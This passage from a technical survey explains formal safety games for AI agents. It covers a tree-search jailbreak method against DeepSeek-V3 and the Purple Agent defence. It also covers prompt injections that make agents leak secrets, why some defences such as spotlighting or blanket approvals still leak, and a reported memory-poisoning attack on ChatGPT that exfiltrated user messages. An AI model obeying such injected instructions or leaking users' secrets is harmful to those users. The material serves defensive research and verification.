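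There are too many possible prompts to test them all, so Han and Zhu explore them with *rapidly exploring random trees*. A robot planner grows such a tree by picking a random point, finding the nearest point already in the tree and adding a short step from there towards the random point, unless an obstacle is in the way. For prompts, the search picks a candidate, finds the stored prompt closest to it in meaning, generates a prompt that lies between the two and sends it to the model. A refusal ends the branch, a harmless answer extends it, and a jailbreak counts as a success.

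Their defence, the Purple Agent, simulates this search ahead of the attacker. It stores every prompt that caused a jailbreak, in the real conversation or in simulation, and blocks new prompts that are very close in meaning to a stored one. The blocked zone resembles a safety margin around known failures, but it rests on the assumption that similar prompts have similar effects, whereas a backward reachable set is derived from how the system moves.

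Han and Zhu describe the goal as a *local ε-equilibrium*. Let v be 1 if the current conversation has led to a jailbreak and 0 if not, and let v̄ be the average success of nearby prompts that the search might sample. The condition is

v̄ ≤ v + ε, with v = 0

If ε is small, few of the sampled variations on the current prompt succeed. This helps predict how an attacker who searches in the same way would fare, but v̄ is an average rather than a maximum, and an attacker needs only one success. With ε = 0.01, an attacker who independently tried 100 nearby prompts could still have a 63% chance of at least one jailbreak. The condition also does not cover prompts further away, and a small v̄ does not show that the defender's strategy is the best available.

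In tests on DeepSeek-V3, a search guided by its earlier successes found fewer jailbreaks when the Purple Agent was active. The benefit shrank as the attacker had more rounds.

| Rounds | Jailbreaks without defence | Jailbreaks with the Purple Agent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 71% |
| 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 | 50% |

Han and Zhu cite the scattered positions of the remaining jailbreaks as evidence of a local equilibrium. The attacker still succeeded in an average of 39 out of 200 rounds, so it could find prompts that worked elsewhere. Search can also supply training examples, which might go beyond close variants of known attacks. *CoDeL* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, pairs an attacker that searches a tree of injections with a defender that learns from both attacked and clean runs.

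## Hidden information: secret leaks and attacks the defender cannot see

Most of the games so far assume that failure is a set of states and that both players see the current state. A secret leak can't be defined as a set of states, because whether a message leaks anything depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different. Hostile text also hides part of the current state from the defender, who often cannot tell a forged email from a genuine one.

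### Comparing two runs

Suppose an agent holds one secret bit and sends one bit to an outsider. Each state below lists the secret first and the message second.

| Agent | Run with secret 0 | Run with secret 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Always sends 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Sends the secret | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Only the last agent leaks, but both of its states also occur in runs of the harmless agents, so it avoids every failure set that all the harmless agents avoid. A monitor that only checks whether each state is in the failure set F therefore cannot stop this leak without also stopping a harmless agent.

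The leaking agent violates *noninterference*. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) gives a simple form of this property, in which any two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same observable output. A violation always consists of two finite runs, so researchers call noninterference a *2-safety* property.

Running two copies of the agent side by side, a technique called *self-composition*, turns the question back into an ordinary safety problem. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) describes the technique. The state of the pair contains both secrets and both messages, the copies receive the same public inputs, and F is the set of states in which the two messages differ. If two copies of the leaking agent start with secrets 0 and 1, they send 0 and 1, so the pair enters F, whereas two copies of a harmless agent never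 do.

Tracking pairs of states enlarges the state space, since n states give up to n² pairs. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) quotes Terauchi and Aiken, who found that automatic tools could not verify many realistic programs in this paired form.

Self-composition can check a finished agent, but it is harder to use for designing a shield. A defender that saw both copies could send the first copy's secret in both, so the messages would always match, yet the same rule would leak the secret in a real run, where there is only one copy. The defender must therefore act in each copy without seeing the other, which requires a game with partial observation.

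Simple noninterference also rejects some harmless programs. If a program's output depends on a coin toss, two runs may differ even though the output reveals nothing about the secret. According to the 2022 paper, the more suitable property requires that every run of one kind have a matching run. This property cannot be expressed with any fixed number of copies.

### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

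Noninterference would also forbid much useful work. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free, even if an attacker is asking. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) therefore asks only whether an injection lets the attacker learn something the task would not reveal anyway.

The method applies to agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text. It compares the real agent with a *reference agent*, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker's input is the same, but the secrets differ and so does what the attacker observes. The real agent is *relatively secure* if any two secrets that produce a leak in it also produce one in the reference agent. Dongol and colleagues first developed this idea for processors that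 run instructions early, based on a guess, which can expose secrets that the program itself would not reveal.

Suppose an email tells the assistant to send the user's calendar, and the assistant obeys. This satisfies relative security, because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference agent send the same calendar. If the email also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant violates relative security, because no email makes the reference agent send that code.

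The criterion is weaker than it sounds because it allows the reference agent a different input for each pair of secrets. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a four-digit PIN once and learn whether the guess is right, and an injection then makes the agent send the PIN. The attacker could already have told any two PINs apart by guessing one of them, so the agent still counts as relatively secure. The agent fails a stricter, *uniform* version defined by Dongol, in which the reference agent's input may depend on the attacker's input but not on the secret.

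### What the attacker sees and controls

A verdict of relative security holds only for a particular threat model, which has three parts.

| Part | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| What the attacker observes | The content and order of messages; their timing; which requests the monitor refuses |
| How the attacker controls the model | The attacker chooses which texts the model obeys and when |
| What an obeyed instruction does | Makes one tool call; runs a whole program; corrupts an answer that the plan uses |

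An important restriction on the attacker's control is that the model obeys only at times fixed in advance, which cannot depend on a secret or on the monitor's replies. Real models, however, do react to refusals, as tests by Xu and colleagues showed.

A *fence* is a monitor that, once the agent first reads untrusted text, removes access to every tool an injection could call. The central theorem is that if the fence never restores access and each injection makes a single call, every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages.

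The proof matches each run of the real agent with one of the reference agent:

1. When the real agent carries out a step of the plan, the reference agent carries out the same step, and the monitor gives both the same answer.
2. When the real agent makes an injected call, the reference agent waits. The injection must come from text the agent has already read, so the fence is up and the monitor refuses the call without any visible effect.
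3. The attacker therefore sees the same messages in both runs, and any leak of the real agent is also a leak of the reference agent.

Other cases need other ways of matching runs. In the calendar example, the real agent sends the calendar at once but the reference agent sends it only at the end of its plan, so Dongol matches one step of the real agent with several steps of the reference agent. To disprove security, Dongol gives two secrets that produce different messages under the same hostile input, and proves that the reference agent cannot distinguish the secrets. A developer can also run each disproof as a test.

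### Verdicts on common defences

Dongol applied these methods to 25 small agents and checked every proof with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Ten agents are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on the threat model. Some of the "secure" verdicts cover only the attack Dongol modelled.

| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the sending tool before the first untrusted read | Secure | No injected message can go out |
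| Withdraw it after that read | Leaks | An injected message can go out in between |
| Allow one message per run | Secure if the plan sends it before reading untrusted text | Otherwise the injection can use up the allowance first |
| Have the user approve the next message, whatever it contains | Leaks | The injection can use the approval first |
| Have the user approve the exact message | Secure unless the attacker sees timing | Only the approved text can go out |
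| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it (*spotlighting*) | Leaks | The model may obey marked text |

The result on approvals supports Gu and Zhu's decision to have each of the release agent's approvals carry a hash of the exact patch. The remaining timing leak is small. If the injection triggers an attempt to send a private text that happens to equal the approved reply, the monitor lets it through and the reply arrives one step early. An attacker who measures the delay learns whether the two texts are equal.

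In Dongol's worst-case analysis, the attacker chooses how the model reacts to marked text, so spotlighting guarantees nothing by itself. A model trained to respect the marks may still resist most attacks, but that has to be tested empirically.

*CaMeL* is a defence that keeps untrusted text away from the planner. A second model without tools reads the text and answers questions about it, and every value carries a tag that marks it as private or public. Dongol tested a simplified version. When the plan asks for a reply based on both the user's notes and an email, the monitor blocks the reply because the notes are private. This prevents a leak, but it also stops the honest reply. In another plan, the agent sends 1 or 0 depending on the second model's answer. Both numbers are public and pass the check, so an injected answer can reveal one bit of the notes by determining which number is sent.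 Dongol did not model CaMeL's stricter mode, which is designed to prevent this.

A fence can also block legitimate work, for example when the plan requires answering an email after reading it. Relative security does not measure this loss because the reference agent runs behind the same fence, so even a monitor that refuses everything is relatively secure.

Making a monitor stricter can change the verdict from secure to insecure. Suppose the plan sends a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection also puts the secret in a web address. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the designer removes the sending tool, the reference agent reveals nothing, so the web request counts as a leak. In the release agent's safety game, by contrast, refusing more actions never made a safe supervisor unsafe.

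Dongol also modelled a reported attack in which a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. Each new conversation loaded the instruction, and ChatGPT then sent the user's messages to the attacker. A fence that restores tools at the start of each conversation fails because loading the memory brings back the hostile text. The fence works again if it treats loading the memory as an untrusted read.

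The framework does not cover hijacking that leaks no secret. An injection that makes the invoice agent pay a fraudster may reveal no secret, so the agent can be relatively secure and still enter F. The release agent's supervisor does not cover leaks through permitted calls, which Gu and Zhu excluded. A designer who wants to prevent both hijacking and leaks therefore needs both kinds of check.

Dongol also excludes tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, and agents whose model chooses every call. These agents have no fixed plan and therefore no reference agent. They include many ordinary agents, which revise their plans after each tool result.

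### One strategy for every possible state

In a safety game with *partial observation*, the defender sees only part of the state, so several states can look the same. A strategy chooses each action based on the history of observations and actions. It wins only if it avoids F in every state consistent with that history.

Suppose an email says that criminals have taken over a supplier's bank account and gives a new account number. The email is either genuine (state G) or forged (state H), and both versions look the same. A payment is due, and the agent can pay either account.

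| Action | G: email genuine | H: email forged |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the old account | Criminals get the money (F) | Correct payment |
| Pay the new account | Correct payment | Criminals get the money (F) |

A defender would win from both G and H if it saw the state, but it loses if it sees only the email, because neither payment is safe in both states.

A classifier for forged emails does not change this result if it can both miss forged emails and flag genuine ones, because both states remain possible whatever it reports. The defender needs an action that is safe in both states, such as handing the case to a human, or one that reliably reveals the state. If the agent can phone the supplier on a number already on file and trust the answer, it wins by calling before it pays the right account. It must remember the answer until it pays. A fence relies on an action that is safe in both states,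 since it refuses the injectable tools whether or not the text is hostile.

The classical solution replaces states with *belief sets*. A belief set B contains every state that is still possible. After action a and observation o, it becomes

B′ = { s′ : a can lead from some s in B to s′, and s′ produces o }

The defender always knows the current belief set, so the game on belief sets has no hidden information. A belief set counts as a failure if it contains any state in F, and the shrinking computation for safety games then works as before. In the example, the first belief set is {G, H}, and the phone call narrows it to {G} or {H}.

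The difficulty is the number of belief sets, since a game with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty ones. The payment game has six states and therefore 63 belief sets. The repaired release net has 32 reachable states and about 4.3 billion belief sets. A particular game may never reach most of its belief sets, but a game with continuous positions can have infinitely many.

### Remembering less than everything

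In *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2027) avoid listing belief sets by finding a few numbers that the defender needs to remember. In their example, a robot moves towards a wall with two doors, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot does not know its height. It passes one beacon, which reports a height either 1 too high or 1 too low, and the robot never learns which.

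If the beacon reports 4.5, the true height is 3.5 or 5.5. The robot can descend by 3 in total, which puts it at 0.5 or 2.5. Both heights lie inside a door, so the robot gets through without learning its true height. It only has to remember the reading w and adjust it with each move, aiming for a value between 1 and 2.

The proof requires the remembered number to mean that the true height is exactly w − 1 or w + 1. If the defender assumed only that the height was anywhere from w − 1 to w + 1, the possible heights would include the wall between the doors, and the proof would fail.

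Their tool, Verena, finds such memories in two phases. It first computes the belief sets after short histories and looks for formulas that differ only in their constants, which it replaces with memory variables. It then solves an ordinary safety game whose states are the values of these variables. If the defender cannot win that game, Verena examines longer histories and tries again. For a strategy to be correct, three conditions must hold:

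- The initial memory covers every possible starting state.
- No winning memory covers a state in F.
- After each action and observation, the updated memory is still winning and covers every state that could have resulted.

Pan and colleagues tested Verena on 30 problems in drone flight, robot navigation, spacecraft landing and network congestion, with continuous states and actions. The defender can win only 20 of them. Verena found a winning strategy or proved that none exists in 29 of the 30 problems, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. When 15 problems with finitely many actions were added, it solved 44 of the 45. A version that kept only the last two or three observations solved 27 of the 45.

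One of the network problems resembles the lost confirmations in Xu and colleagues' tests. A sender tries a higher rate but doesn't learn until the next round whether it lost data. Verena's memory therefore included the rate whose result was still pending, just as a payment agent should remember a transfer with an unknown outcome.

The method is not guaranteed to finish, even when a winning strategy exists. Verena also requires the rules of the game to be written as formulas in linear arithmetic, and none of the problems involved language. To apply it to an agent, a designer would first have to reduce emails and tool results to a small set of facts, including which hostile variants could look the same. CoER, the trained injection game, also has partial observation, but its training does not check every state consistent with the history.

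### Security games in cryptography

Cryptographers use "security game" in a different sense, to mean a test that defines what "secure" means. A *challenger* follows a fixed script, and an adversary with stated powers tries to make the system fail. The system is secure if no efficient adversary succeeds much more often than a baseline. Nobody computes a winning region or a strategy for the defender, and the definition tolerates a small probability of failure.

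Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They define an *AIOracle* as a system that learns a model from data and then answers prompts, which covers chatbots, classifiers and agents. A condition φ holds for a prompt, its context and the answer if the answer is correct, useful and harmless.

*Completeness* describes behaviour without an attack. A system is p-complete if its answers satisfy φ with probability at least p for prompts and contexts chosen by any efficient procedure that has no access to the model. For robustness, the adversary may also have some of four powers: to see the model, query it, alter its training data or insert text into its context. The adversary wins if the answer violates φ, except in trivial cases such as teaching the model that elephants can fly and then asking about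 it. The adversary's *advantage* is

advantage = probability that the adversary wins − (1 − p)

If a system fails on 2% of ordinary requests and an adversary can raise this to 5%, the adversary's advantage is 3 percentage points. A system is ε-secure if no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε.

The main positive result is a theorem about a system in which a "creative" part proposes an answer and a "boring" part accepts or rejects it, much as a shield checks an agent's proposals. If both parts are complete and secure, so is the whole system. The proof adds the parts' failure probabilities, so if an adversary can make one part fail in at most 5% of cases and the other in at most 3%, the whole system fails in at most 8%.

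This argument works only if φ accepts an empty answer after a justified rejection. Otherwise, the creative part could produce a useful but harmful answer every time, and a perfect filter would reject them all. The user would never get an answer, even though both parts worked correctly.

Villa and colleagues also prove that strict confidentiality of training data conflicts with completeness. Their confidentiality game again compares two cases. The challenger trains a model on one of two datasets that differ in a single record, and the adversary has to guess which. Suppose the adversary can never guess correctly with probability above 1/2 + ε, and the model has to tell cats from dogs after training on n labelled pictures. Swapping the labels one at a time turns a cat-and-dog classifier into one with the names reversed, and each swap can change the model's behaviour only slightly. The model's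 accuracy is therefore at most

1/2 + nε

With 1,000 pictures and ε = 0.0001, the accuracy cannot exceed 60%. The bound allows perfect accuracy once ε reaches 1/(2n) (0.0005 here). The conflict therefore arises only under the very strict confidentiality that cryptographers usually require.

Villa and colleagues state that nobody can write φ as a program. Their theorems can still relate a system's security to that of its parts, but they cannot establish that any particular part is secure. Solving a safety game requires a failure set that a computer can check, so the game's designer has to replace "harmful" with something narrower, such as a release that goes live during a freeze.
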